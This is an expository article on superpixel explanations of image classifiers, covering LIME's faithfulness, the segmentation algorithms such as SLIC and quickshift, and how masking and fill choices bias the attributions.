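# Superpixel explanations of image classifiers and their faithfulness to the network

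## Explaining a classifier's decision by regions of the image

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes in a picture and gives a score to each label on a fixed list. Superpixel explanations are used to find out which parts of the picture a given score depends on. The explainer divides the picture into superpixels, which are groups of pixels, usually adjacent and similar in colour, that it treats as single units. It hides some of these regions, records how the score changes, and then highlights the regions that seemed to matter. The approach belongs to explainable AI, the field that studies how people can understand and check what machine-learning systems do.

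*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), contains a well-known example. The researchers gave Inception, an image classifier from Google, a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. The network's highest score went to "electric guitar", at 0.32, ahead of "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. For each of these labels, LIME returned the photograph with at most ten superpixels visible and the rest greyed out. The patches for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which the researchers took to be the reason for the mistake. Although a few patches of a photograph are limited evidence, they concluded that the explanation "enhances trust in the classifier" despite the wrong label, because the network was picking up on things that a person would find natural.

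The network receives the photograph as a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) cropped pictures to this size for the six pretrained networks in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image of this size contains 150,528 numbers. The network outputs one score per class, so a network trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet challenge, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, outputs 1,000 scores. Each explanation concerns one score, which is why the guitar photograph has different highlighted patches for each label.

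LIME is a model-agnostic explainer, which means that it uses only the classifier's input images and output scores. It needs no access to the network's weights (the numbers set by training) or its inner activations (the values its units take on for a particular image). In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) contrast such methods with model-specific ones, which draw on the internals of a particular type of model. Ribeiro and colleagues made LIME model-agnostic so that it would work on any classifier, including ones not yet invented, and so that users could compare very different models with the same tool. By January 2025, according to the survey, 21,343 papers had cited the original LIME paper.

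A segmentation algorithm first divides the photograph into non-overlapping regions called superpixels. The explainer then makes altered copies of the photograph. For each copy, a mask specifies which superpixels to hide, and a fill, such as grey or the region's own average colour, replaces them. The explainer runs the classifier on every copy and records the score for the chosen class. It then fits a surrogate model, a simple and usually linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels were visible. The surrogate's weight for a superpixel serves as that superpixel's attribution, a score for how much it contributed to the output. Finally, the explainer displays the superpixels with the largest positive weights. In the standard software, as described in *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), each superpixel has an even chance of being visible in any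 one copy, the explainer makes 1,000 copies, and the user typically looks at the top five regions.

### Why regions and not single pixels

The simplest reason to use regions instead of pixels is that there are far fewer of them. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so hiding them one at a time would take 50,176 queries. A linear surrogate with a weight for every pixel would have 50,176 unknowns, and infinitely many settings of those weights would fit the outputs of 1,000 queries equally well. If the segmentation algorithm instead produces 60 regions, about the average that Garreau and Mardaoui observed with LIME's default algorithm on 299 by 299 images, 1,000 queries give more than sixteen outputs per unknown, and fitting the weights becomes an ordinary statistical problem.

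*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that slides a small square window over the image, replaces the window's contents with other plausible pixel values, and measures how much the class probability changes. The researchers expected a single pixel to have little effect, but replacing one had a measurable effect on AlexNet, an early and influential image network. They could not make sense of the sign of that effect, which indicates whether a pixel counted for or against the class. Larger windows gave a smoother and more readable picture, but very large ones gave a blurry one, so the researchers settled on 10 by 10 pixels as a good compromise. The reason to use groups of pixels is therefore that single-pixel effects, though they exist, are hard to interpret.

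Neither of these reasons is specific to superpixels. The windows in that experiment were overlapping squares, and a plain grid of 60 tiles would reduce the number of unknowns just as well. The additional argument for superpixels is that people can interpret them. Ribeiro and colleagues hold that users can't be expected to understand a prediction through hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even if they can inspect every weight, and that an explanation may therefore need different inputs from the model's. A person can recognise a superpixel as "the fretboard" or "the dog's ear", which is impossible with a single pixel. In their set-up, the classifier uses the colour values of every pixel, while the explanation deliberately uses the presence or absence of patches.

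Once the regions are fixed, every pixel in a region gets the same attribution. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) defends this on the ground that neighbouring pixels with the same texture and meaning should affect the output alike, but it also points out that the search for superpixels is statistically independent of the network's training objective. The classifier may therefore not treat a patch of uniform colour as a unit. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) similarly warns that ready-made superpixels may overlook what is relevant to the model's prediction and so misguide the explanation. Some behaviour cannot be explained by regions at all. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" because of the tone of the whole picture, which a list of present and absent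 patches cannot describe.

### What it means for an explanation to be good

People who call an explanation "faithful" can have quite different merits in mind, and an explanation can have one of them and lack another.

Local fidelity is how well the surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image. Researchers often measure it by R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate accounts for. An R² of 1 means the surrogate predicts every output exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average output. Local fidelity is a property of the whole set of weights and concerns only images near the original.

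A faithful attribution marks the input features that affect the classifier's output. Researchers usually check this with two tests. A deletion test removes regions from the image, highest-scoring first, and the classifier's confidence should fall quickly if the attribution is good. An insertion test starts from a fully masked image and restores the regions in the same order, and the confidence should rise quickly. Each test is scored by the area under the confidence curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

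An explanation whose surrogate fits the network well can still do worse on insertion and deletion tests than one whose surrogate fits poorly. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) applied LIME to a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms, and varied only how the page was segmented. Of the nine segmentations they tried, the one with the highest R² (0.571) used a box around each piece of text and a single region for the rest of the page. Its insertion score was poor (0.179) and its deletion score was the worst of the nine (0.359). SLIC, a standard superpixel algorithm, had the lowest R² (0.218) but did better on both tests, scoring 0.374 for insertion and 0.089 for deletion. The comparison is imperfect because different segmentations hide different areas as a test proceeds. Even so, the result is not surprising, because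 the surrogate learns from copies of the page with roughly half the regions hidden at random, whereas an insertion test begins with an empty page. A good fit on those copies need not carry over to the test.

Faithfulness to the process is more demanding because it requires the units and steps in the explanation to match those of the network's own computation. Garreau and Mardaoui give a toy example in which the computation is known, because they wrote the classifier themselves. It outputs 1 if every pixel in a certain fixed shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an image contains the shape, the shape spans several superpixels, and hidden superpixels are filled with black. If LIME gives all the altered copies about equal weight, it assigns the same positive score to each superpixel that contains part of the shape and almost zero to the others. These scores correctly identify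 the regions that affect the output, but they are wrong as an account of the computation. The surrogate adds up a share from each region, while the detector checks that every pixel in the shape passes the threshold, so hiding any one of these regions changes its output to 0.

A model-agnostic explainer cannot by itself establish that its explanation is faithful to a network's internal process, because it uses only the network's outputs. Suppose two networks return identical scores for every possible image but compute them by different internal steps. Given the same masks, the explainer must produce the same explanation for both. If that explanation correctly describes the steps of one network, it misdescribes those of the other. A user has to examine a network's internal steps to know whether the explanation describes them correctly.

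Finally, plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, regardless of what the network does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made the standard case for separating it from faithfulness, which they describe as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They were writing about language systems, but their argument applies to images with little change. They imagine an explainer that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the explanations with meaningful words more, so they would rely on the model at the right moments and perform better at their task, even though none of the explanations described how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement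 of an explanation's quality. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge consults a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation gives the model's real reasons.

An explanation can also look odd but be faithful to the classifier, and such an explanation can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. When it mislabelled a husky as a wolf, LIME's explanation picked out the background, which was what the classifier had relied on. The researchers showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students with training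 in machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The sample was small and the same people answered twice, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish only between plausibility and faithfulness. The finer division within faithfulness corresponds to two indirect tests that, by their account, researchers use. One checks whether the explanation can reproduce the model's decisions, and the other checks whether erasing the supposedly important parts of the input changes those decisions. Both tests are useful, but an explanation can pass them even if the model computes its answer in some other way. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation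 and must lose information, so there will always be a counterexample, and it is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

### From a highlighted region to the network

A region highlighted as important to one successful network is weak evidence about what matters to another network, or to the people whose judgements the network predicts. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained models on top of six pretrained networks to predict people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated pictures looked, then produced attribution maps with LIME and two other methods. Even among models that predicted the ratings about equally well, maps from different architectures generally agreed only weakly. The maps aren't necessarily wrong, since the networks may have relied on different parts of the pictures.

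The explanation of the guitar photograph can be read in several ways. The weakest claim is that Inception's score for "electric guitar" tends to be higher in altered copies where the fretboard patches are visible than in copies where they are grey. A stronger claim is that the pixels of the fretboard itself are responsible for this difference, rather than, say, the sharp edge that appears when a grey patch replaces them. An even stronger claim is that the network contains something like a fretboard detector, whose output feeds into the label. Ribeiro and colleagues published the picture without a measurement that would decide between these readings. They did measure faithfulness elsewhere in the same paper, and LIME recovered over 90% of the features that the classifiers were known to use, but those classifiers were small decision trees and sparse logistic regressions that sorted book and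 DVD reviews by the words in them.

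## How segmentation algorithms divide an image into superpixels

Before LIME sent any altered copies of the image to Inception, a segmentation algorithm had divided it into patches based on the colours and positions of the pixels. Every patch in the guitar explanation, including those on the fretboard, came from that set. *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation* (Garreau, 2022) names four algorithms that often prepare images for other computer-vision programs: Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's graph merging, quickshift, SLIC and compact watershed. LIME uses quickshift by default. All four take an image and a few settings and return a region number for each pixel, but they build the regions in different ways and make mistakes on different images.

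### Why computer vision tolerated too many regions

These algorithms were designed for computer vision tasks other than explaining classifiers. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher (2004), in *Efficient Graph-Based Image Segmentation*, wanted a method as broadly useful as edge detection, for tasks such as stereo vision, motion estimation and object recognition. Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, listed object segmentation, depth estimation and models of the human body among the existing uses of superpixels. In these applications, superpixels save time and memory because a later program works on hundreds of regions instead of hundreds of thousands of pixels.

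Researchers accepted over-segmentation, the division of an object into more pieces than it has meaningful parts, because extra boundaries are a much smaller problem than missing ones. Suppose a later program has to outline a dog by labeling each superpixel. If the dog consists of thirty superpixels, the program can label all thirty "dog", and the boundaries between them do little harm. If one superpixel covers both the dog's leg and some of the lawn, any single label for it is wrong for some of its pixels.

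The usual measures of superpixel quality have the same bias. Achanta and colleagues used 300 photographs from the Berkeley benchmark, each with about ten outlines drawn by people. Boundary recall is the fraction of the human-drawn edges that lie within two pixels of a superpixel boundary, so adding boundaries can never lower it. Under-segmentation error measures how far superpixels leak across the human outlines, and smaller superpixels generally leak less. Both measures compare the superpixels with what people see, and neither involves a classifier.

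### Graph merging

Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher treat the image as a graph in which each pixel is a node and has a link to each of its eight neighbours. The weight of a link is the difference in brightness between its two pixels. The program first blurs the image very slightly to remove digitisation artefacts and then works as follows:

1. Sort all the links from the smallest weight to the largest.
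2. Make every pixel a region of its own.
3. Go through the links in order. Whenever a link of weight w connects two different regions A and B, merge them if w ≤ min(Int(A) + k/|A|, Int(B) + k/|B|).

Here |A| is the number of pixels in A, and k is a constant the user chooses. Int(A), the internal difference, is the largest weight among the links that joined A's pixels, or 0 if A is a single pixel.

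With k = 300 and brightness values from 0 to 255, two single pixels always merge if their link is considered while each is still its own region, because the threshold for each is 0 + 300/1 = 300 and no link can be heavier than 255. A region of 1,000 pixels has an allowance of only 0.3 on top of its internal difference. It can't merge across a link heavier than 2.3 if it is a smooth wall with an internal difference of 2, or heavier than 25.3 if it is rough grass with an internal difference of 25. The rule therefore allows larger differences within regions that already vary a lot, and Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher show a street scene in which it keeps an uneven grassy slope in one piece. For colour images, they run the procedure separately on the red, green and blue values, and put two neighbouring pixels in the same region only if all three runs do.

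The constant k sets the scale of the regions. A higher value tends to produce larger regions, but small ones remain if they differ sharply enough from their surroundings. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher used 150 for images of 128 by 128 pixels and 300 for images of 320 by 240 or larger. The released code also has a minimum region size. Felzenszwalb's *Graph Based Image Segmentation* shows results with k = 500 and a minimum of 50 pixels, and with k = 1,000 and a minimum of 100. No setting fixes the number of regions or makes their shapes regular, so one image may have a huge background region next to dozens of slivers.

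The merging rule uses the smallest difference along the border between two regions, so a single weak spot in an outline can join an object to its background. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher acknowledge this but report that the method works well in practice. The median difference would be more robust, but they prove that using it makes finding a good segmentation NP-hard, which means no efficient general procedure is known. They also prove that their algorithm's result is neither too coarse nor too fine. They define those terms by the algorithm's own test for a boundary, so the proof doesn't guarantee that regions match objects.

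The algorithm can also merge two objects when the brightness changes gradually from one to the other, as it did with part of a wall and the grass in a photograph of two baseball players. At sharp edges, it sometimes creates an extra region, a strip one or two pixels wide whose colour is halfway between those of, for example, a jacket and its background. Noise can turn a bright speck into its own region, which is one reason the algorithm blurs the image and sets a minimum region size. A wire that contrasts strongly with the sky can remain a separate region if it exceeds that size, because the rule ignores shape.

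The standard version of Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's algorithm cannot handle occlusion. If a post stands in front of a dog, the two visible halves of the dog become separate regions because no pixel in one half is linked directly to a pixel in the other. They also tried linking each pixel to the ten pixels most similar to it in position and colour, anywhere in the image. That version grouped most of the scattered red flowers in a garden into one region.

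### Quickshift

In *Quick Shift and Kernel Methods for Mode Seeking* (2008), Vedaldi and Soatto introduced quickshift as a general way to cluster data, with image segmentation as one application. To segment an image, it treats each pixel as a point in a five-dimensional space, with two dimensions for position and three for colour. The version Garreau describes, from the Python library scikit-image, measures colour in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances roughly match perceived differences.

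The program begins by estimating how crowded the space is around each pixel. The density at a pixel is

P = Σ exp(−(ds² + dc²) / (2·ks²)),

where the sum runs over the pixels in a square window around it, ds is the distance in the image, dc is the distance in colour, and ks is a setting called the kernel size. A close neighbour of the same colour adds nearly 1 to the sum, while a pixel that is far away or very different in colour adds almost nothing. The program then links each pixel to the nearest pixel in the window, by five-dimensional distance, that has a higher density. Anyone who follows these links from pixel to pixel climbs towards a local peak. Finally, the program removes every link longer than a maximum distance, dm, and each group of pixels that remains linked together is a superpixel.

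The defaults in scikit-image are a kernel size of 5 and a maximum distance of 10. A larger kernel covers a larger neighbourhood and smooths out small peaks, and a larger maximum distance leaves more links in place. Vedaldi and Soatto present the maximum distance as a way to balance too many fragments against too few. A third setting, the ratio, sets the weight of colour relative to position. None of these settings directly specifies the number of regions.

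Quickshift is particularly bad at segmenting flat areas. On a blank wall, the true colour is the same everywhere, so small differences in density come only from noise in the camera's sensor, but each chance peak still becomes a region. For a slightly simplified version of the algorithm, Garreau proves that a flat patch contains on average about one peak per π·dm² pixels, as long as dm is no more than three times ks. With the default settings, that is one peak per 314 pixels, so a blank patch of 100 by 100 pixels would break into about 32 regions. In one photograph, the default settings split a fairly uniform rectangle into 56 regions.

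The same settings also give different numbers of regions at different resolutions. Garreau segmented a photograph at half size and got 20 superpixels. At full size the same settings gave 87, and doubling the kernel size reduced the number to 19. According to his theory, doubling both the kernel size and the maximum distance should divide the number of regions by four. On 748 photographs from the ImageNet challenge, selected because each had a large area of uniform colour, the average factor was 3.7 when he set no maximum distance but 14.4 when he started from the defaults of 5 and 10. The rule is therefore unreliable for the library's default settings.

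Quickshift does well at sharp edges. A pixel close to the border between blue and red areas has fewer neighbours of its own colour, so the density falls towards the border from both sides. The links therefore lead away from the border, and few regions cross it. Garreau's proof of this assumes little noise and a colour difference of at least 3ks, which is 15 CIELAB units at the default kernel size. The proof does not cover fainter edges. A thin scratch whose colour is only a few units from the background can end up in a background region, because the link from the scratch to the denser background is too short for the program to cut.

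Quickshift searches for links only within the window, so two parts of an object separated by a wide post usually fall into different regions. However, links can jump over intervening pixels, and Achanta and colleagues point out that the quickshift code they tested does not ensure each superpixel is one connected piece.

### SLIC

SLIC, short for simple linear iterative clustering, lets the user request a particular number of regions. Achanta and colleagues based it on k-means, a clustering method that assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. SLIC compares each centre only with nearby pixels, rather than with every pixel in the image as ordinary k-means does.

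The inputs are an image of N pixels and the desired number of superpixels, k, which has nothing to do with the constant k in graph merging. The procedure has five steps:

1. Place k centres on a regular grid with spacing S = √(N/k), so that each has roughly an S by S square to itself.
2. Move each centre to the spot with the least local contrast among the nine pixels around it, so that it doesn't start on an edge or a noisy pixel.
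3. Compare each centre with the pixels in a 2S by 2S window around it, and assign each pixel to the centre with the smallest distance D.
4. Move each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeat the assignment. Ten rounds are enough for most images.
5. Give any stray pixels that are cut off from their region to a neighbouring one.

The distance combines colour and position:

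D = √(dc² + (ds/S)²·m²)

In this formula, dc is the difference in CIELAB colour between the pixel and the centre, and ds is their distance in the image. Dividing by S puts the distance in units of the grid spacing. The compactness setting m determines how much position counts relative to colour. Achanta and colleagues use m = 10 by default and give a range of 1 to 40.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has N = 50,176. If a user asks for 50 superpixels, S is about 31.7. In this example, one pixel lies 10 pixels from centre A, with a colour difference of 15, and 28 pixels from centre B, with a colour difference of 5. With m = 10, its distance is about 15.3 to A and 10.2 to B, so it joins B, the centre closer to it in colour. With m = 40, the distances are about 19.6 and 35.7, so it joins A, the centre closer to it in the image. The pixel switches from B to A at an m of about 17. A low m gives ragged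 regions that follow the outlines in the picture, while a high m gives compact, regular regions that cut across some outlines.

SLIC also has a version that sets compactness automatically, using the largest colour distance within a superpixel, according to *Superpixels and Polygons* (2017). Achanta and colleagues found that this made the regions more consistently compact but reduced boundary recall.

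In a flat area the colour term is close to zero for every centre, so SLIC assigns pixels by position alone and cuts a blank wall into pieces of about S by S pixels. It can also miss thin objects. When the centres are 32 pixels apart, a wire two pixels wide will often have no centre of its own, so its pixels join a background region however strongly they contrast with it. *Dynamic Spectral Residual Superpixels* presents a variant of SLIC meant to keep fine details and avoid needless cuts in large uniform areas. Noise makes the borders more ragged when m is low. The local window and the final clean-up keep each region in one place, so if something hides the middle of an object, the two visible halves end up in separate superpixels.

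Achanta and colleagues compared SLIC with earlier algorithms, including graph merging and quickshift. The first two columns of numbers are for about 500 superpixels per image.

| Algorithm | Boundary recall (higher is better) | Under-segmentation error (lower is better) | Time for a 2048 by 1536 image | Control over the number of regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph merging | 0.84 | 0.23 | 18.19 s | No |
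| Quickshift | 0.79 | 0.20 | 181 s | No |
| SLIC | 0.82 | 0.19 | 14.94 s | Yes |

These figures come from SLIC's inventors, though they report that graph merging did slightly better on boundary recall at SLIC's default compactness. The differences in accuracy are small. The last column probably matters more for explaining a classifier, because the surrogate has to learn one weight per region.

### Compact watershed

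Watershed algorithms start from a gradient image, which records how sharply brightness changes at each pixel, and treat it as a landscape in which uniform areas are valleys and edges are ridges. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019), which compares the four algorithms on images of malaria-infected blood cells, describes the procedure as a gradual flood. The program places a set of markers, each with its own label, and puts the pixels next to them in a queue ordered by gradient. It repeatedly takes the next pixel from the queue, gives it the label of its labelled neighbours if these agree, and adds its unlabelled neighbours to the queue. Pixels that still have no label when the queue is empty form the watershed lines between regions.

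The original watershed method often produces regions that are very irregular in size and shape, and Achanta and colleagues judged that it follows image boundaries poorly. The compact version favours pixels near a region's seed point, or marker, by weighing their distance from it against the difference in grey value, much as SLIC weighs position against colour. The number of markers sets the approximate number of regions, and the weight on distance controls how regular they are. *Hierarchical Histogram Threshold Segmentation* (2024) groups the algorithm with other watershed methods that produce fine-grained partitions.

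Compact watershed's weaknesses come from its markers and the landscape. Noise creates small false ridges and valleys, but the fixed set of markers keeps each valley from becoming a region. A blank wall has no ridges, so the distance rule divides it into fairly even cells around the markers. A thin object that contains no marker can't have its own region, and an object divided by a post in front of it needs a marker on each side. If the gradient comes from a greyscale copy, two areas of different colour but equal brightness have no ridge between them. Schallner and colleagues also expect compact watershed to do worse where the important features are large and uneven, because it cuts the image into small regions of similar size.

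### The classifier has no part in the partition

The formulas above contain colours, positions and user-chosen settings, but no scores, class labels or network weights. Replacing Inception with another network therefore doesn't change the regions SLIC returns for the same image and settings. In the guitar photograph, one partition can supply the patches for all three labels.

The segmentation settings can change an explanation even when the network stays the same. In the SLIC example, raising m from 10 to 40 moves the pixel from B's region to A's. All the pixels in a region share one attribution, so the pixel now gets A's score. Quickshift in scikit-image also introduces variation by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the densities to break ties. In a computer drawing with a uniform background, the boundaries of the background regions can therefore depend on chance.

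A region may still coincide with something the network uses, because strong edges often mark the outlines of objects, and a network trained to recognise objects may well respond to those outlines. But the segmentation algorithm cannot check this, and a neat outline around the fretboard is evidence only that the fretboard differs in colour from its surroundings.

Over-segmentation also does more harm in an explanation than in the applications that superpixels came from. A program that outlines objects can give the same label to all the pieces of a wall. LIME has no step that merges pieces, so the 56 regions in Garreau's uniform rectangle would add 56 weights to the surrogate. If the algorithm cuts a dog's ear into six pieces, LIME estimates six separate effects, and a copy of the image with one piece hidden still shows the other five.

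## Masking superpixels and querying the classifier

LIME hides many superpixels at once, in random combinations, because hiding one piece of a dog's ear leaves the other pieces visible. The classifier needs a value for every pixel, so the explainer has to fill the hidden regions with something, and that fill can itself change the output.

### The mask and the altered image

For an image with d superpixels, a mask is a list of d zeros and ones, z = (z₁, …, z_d), or z ∈ {0,1}^d in mathematical notation. The entry z_j is 1 if superpixel j is on (visible) and 0 if it is off (hidden). The explainer also prepares a fill image, r, of the same size as the original image, x. For every pixel u in superpixel j, the altered image x′ has the value

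x′_u = z_j·x_u + (1 − z_j)·r_u.

If the superpixel is on, the second term is zero and the pixel keeps its original value. If it is off, the first term is zero and the pixel takes the fill value. For a colour image, the explainer applies the formula separately to the red, green and blue values.

By default, LIME fills each hidden superpixel with its own mean colour, according to Garreau and Mardaoui. If a superpixel had three pixels with red values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, each would get a red value of 0.5. The user can instead choose one colour for all hidden superpixels.

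For each of its 1,000 copies of the photograph, LIME in effect tosses a fair coin to decide whether to hide each superpixel. With 60 superpixels there are 2^60 possible masks, or more than a billion billion, so the copies are a tiny sample. An average copy has 30 hidden superpixels, and about 97% of copies have between 22 and 38. The chance that a copy has five or fewer is about five in a trillion. LIME therefore almost never tests what happens when a single superpixel disappears from an otherwise intact photograph, but it does sometimes hide several related superpixels together. If a dog's ear consists of six superpixels, all six are hidden in one copy out of 64 on average, or about 16 of the 1,000.

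For each copy, the explainer records a score, which may be a probability or the raw number from which the network calculates the probability. After 1,000 queries, the explainer has 1,000 masks, each paired with one score, and it calculates the attributions from these pairs alone.

### What each fill removes and what it leaves

Filling a region with its mean colour removes its texture and shading but keeps its overall colour and often its outline. This suits superpixels poorly, because segmentation algorithms group pixels of similar colour, and the more uniform a region is, the less the fill changes it. A perfectly flat region doesn't change at all, so the classifier's output can't depend on whether it is "hidden". LIME would therefore give a plain blue sky a score of about zero, apart from sampling noise, even if the network relied heavily on it. With a linear classifier, the score depends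 directly on the difference between the original pixels and the fill.

Changing the fill colour doesn't always help. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight simple fills on a photograph of the class "band-aid" that LIME's default settings had failed to explain. The fills included black, several median colours, and the mean colour of the superpixel, of the whole image and of the neighbouring superpixels. None made the band-aid the most important region. Lindl and colleagues say such failures can generally happen because the fill closely resembles what it replaces or because the shape of the superpixel reveals its contents. They chose the image because LIME failed on it, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Their evidence that the network used the band-aid is also indirect, since it comes from a map of how sensitive the output is to small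 changes in each pixel.

Filling a superpixel with black removes its texture and colour, unless the region is already black. An introductory article by Explainable Intelligent Systems gives the example of a toucan, whose black body may seem less important than it is when masked with black. Elsewhere, black fill adds sharp edges along the border of the hidden region, and convolutional networks have filters that respond to edges. Telnoff and colleagues masked regions of scanned documents with a single predefined colour. On most pages, white would look like blank paper and black like a redaction.

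The grey used for masking is usually the average colour of the training photographs. Many programs subtract this average from an image before the network processes it, so a grey patch becomes zeros. Large, uniform grey patches are unusual in photographs, though, so the mask may not be neutral.

Blurring avoids hard colour changes but leaves much of the content in place. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) blurred 2,000 photographs completely, and the classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among 1,000 classes.

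They also compared fills on 1,000 photographs of birds, replacing only the bird. The classifier Inception-v3 labelled 92.3% of the originals correctly. It still labelled 26.4% correctly when the bird was blurred, 13.3% when it was grey, 8.9% when another network had painted plausible background over it, and 4.4% when it was random noise. Noise may have lowered accuracy partly by disrupting the network's response to the rest of the picture, so a low figure doesn't prove that a fill is good.

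### When the classifier reacts to the mask

In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a photograph of a freight car, the classifier gave the correct class a probability of 0.832. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 in a LIME copy where the car was still present but grey patches covered much of the background. A likely explanation for the larger drop is that the network was trained on ordinary photographs, which are very different from one full of irregular grey patches. The background may have mattered to the network, but it is hard to believe that it mattered so much more than the car.

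Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, systematically studied missingness bias, their term for errors caused by the way researchers hide part of an image rather than by the loss of what was there. They compared two networks of similar size on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, slides small filters across the image and so needs a value at every pixel. ViT-S, a vision transformer, cuts the image into square patches and converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. It processes the tokens as a set, which can be any size, so Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the patches they wanted to remove. For ResNet-50, they painted the same patches black.

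When the researchers blacked out half of the 16-by-16-pixel patches at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while ViT-S's predictions stayed spread fairly evenly over the classes. With a quarter of the image black, ResNet-50's new predictions were already largely unrelated to the picture, while those of ViT-S tended to stay close in meaning to its original label. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, which is hard to explain by a loss of evidence.

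The bias made LIME's explanations of ResNet-50 depend on the fill colour. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum value. For ResNet-50, the top regions under any two colours overlapped little more than randomly chosen regions would. For ViT-S, the explanations were necessarily the same every time because dropping tokens involves no colour, so their consistency isn't evidence that they are correct.

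Second, they hid the regions that LIME ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, LIME's regions did no better than random ones or regions from LIME explanations of a different network. For ViT-S, regions from its own explanations did best. The ResNet-50 result doesn't prove that its explanations were worthless, because this test also paints regions black and so has the same weakness. When they retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches missing from its training images, the test distinguished its own explanations from random ones.

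Most of these experiments used square patches, but the bias also appeared with superpixels. Jain and colleagues hid 50 SLIC superpixels in each image, using images that had more than 130 superpixels, and ResNet-50 was again strongly affected. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a more direct comparison. They hid more and more of each image in random order and measured ResNet-50's accuracy. The table shows the area under the accuracy curve, where higher values mean that the network remained more accurate as more of the image was hidden. Layer masking, their own method, keeps the hidden pixels out of the network's calculations as far as possible.

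| How the region is hidden | Quickshift superpixels | SLIC superpixels | 16 by 16 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.395 | 0.347 | 0.181 |
| Grey fill | 0.463 | 0.418 | 0.240 |
| Layer masking | 0.551 | 0.542 | 0.577 |

Superpixels were affected much less than squares. With black squares, hiding patches at random did even more damage than hiding the most relevant ones first, which gave an area of 0.340. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to the scattered squares, which look like a maze or a crossword. With superpixels, hiding the most relevant regions first did more damage, as expected. The maze effect therefore comes partly from the square grid, and the most extreme results for squares cannot be applied directly to LIME's usual regions. But the gap between black fill and layer masking is still considerable for both kinds of superpixel.

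The outline of a hidden object can also bias the output. If a black patch has the exact shape of a pair of sunglasses, the network may still predict "sunglasses". To test this, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered whole objects, then cut each mask into four pieces and moved the pieces to opposite corners of the image. The rearranged mask covers the same area in the same colour but has no recognisable shape. For sunglasses and obelisks, black and grey masks in the shape of the object reduced accuracy much less than layer masking did, which suggests that the network recognised the objects from the shape of the mask. The fill colour can instead lead the network to a wrong label. With black fill, ResNet-50 often labelled a prairie grouse as a black grouse. A superpixel that closely follows an object's edge is particularly likely to reveal the object's shape, so the accurate boundaries that computer-vision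 researchers value can be a disadvantage for masking.

### Changing the network or correcting its outputs

Dropping tokens avoids the need for a fill, but it requires a vision transformer and access to the network's internal steps, so an explainer that uses it is no longer model-agnostic. Tokens also don't follow superpixel boundaries, because each one represents a square of the image. When a superpixel covered only part of a square, Jain and colleagues dropped the entire token, which removed somewhat more of the image than the mask specified.

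Layer masking does something similar for convolutional networks. At each layer, it discards the values that depend only on hidden pixels. It also adds a thin strip of values along the border of the visible area, averaged from their visible neighbours, to avoid a sudden jump to zero. When Balasubramanian and Feizi hid half of the squares this way, ResNet-50 kept over 70% accuracy on ImageNet.

They also ran LIME with each kind of masking on 512 images, using quickshift regions, and then covered the top 20 regions with grey. Accuracy fell to 0.570 for explanations made with black fill, 0.348 for grey fill, and 0.229 for layer masking. Lower is better, since hiding the regions that matter should reduce accuracy. If anything, a test that uses grey should favour explanations made with grey, so the result is good evidence for layer masking. Its explanations also overlapped more with the labelled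 object, but that is weaker evidence because a network may rely on the background.

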